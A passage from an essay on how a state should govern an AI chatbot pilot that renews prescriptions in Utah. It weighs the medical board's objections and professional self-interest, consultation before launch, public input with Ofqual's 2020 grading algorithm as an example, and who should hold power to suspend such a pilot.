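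A chatbot couldn't prevent all of those deaths, because it can't make an expensive drug affordable, and this one completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. If it could, a six-month delay would be very hard to defend. Consultation needn't have delayed the pilot, which started at least five weeks after the agreement was signed. That was enough time to show the drug list to the medical board. The argument about delay is stronger against suspending a service that patients already rely on, so a state should decide before launch how they would get their medicines if it stopped.

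Most people can't assess an AI model's design, but they can say which errors matter most to them and what they would accept in exchange for faster service. Their lack of technical expertise is therefore not a good reason to exclude them from decisions about where AI is used. When Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, the statisticians had the technical knowledge, but students could see that a grade based on their school's past results was unfair to them. Ofqual needed to hear from both groups before results day.

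Professions also have their own interests to protect. Doctors earn money from visits that an AI service could replace. Utah's board also overstated its case. According to the state's memo, doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's permission. If the board had a veto, it might block a service that was safer than current practice.

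A self-interested objection can still be right. The board's concerns about particular drugs were factual ones that other clinicians could check, and the state accepted several of them. Doctronic has at least as strong an interest in the opposite outcome, and it supplied most of the data. Utah could show the board proposals early and publish answers to its objections, while leaving the power to suspend a pilot with a body that neither employs doctors nor promotes AI companies.
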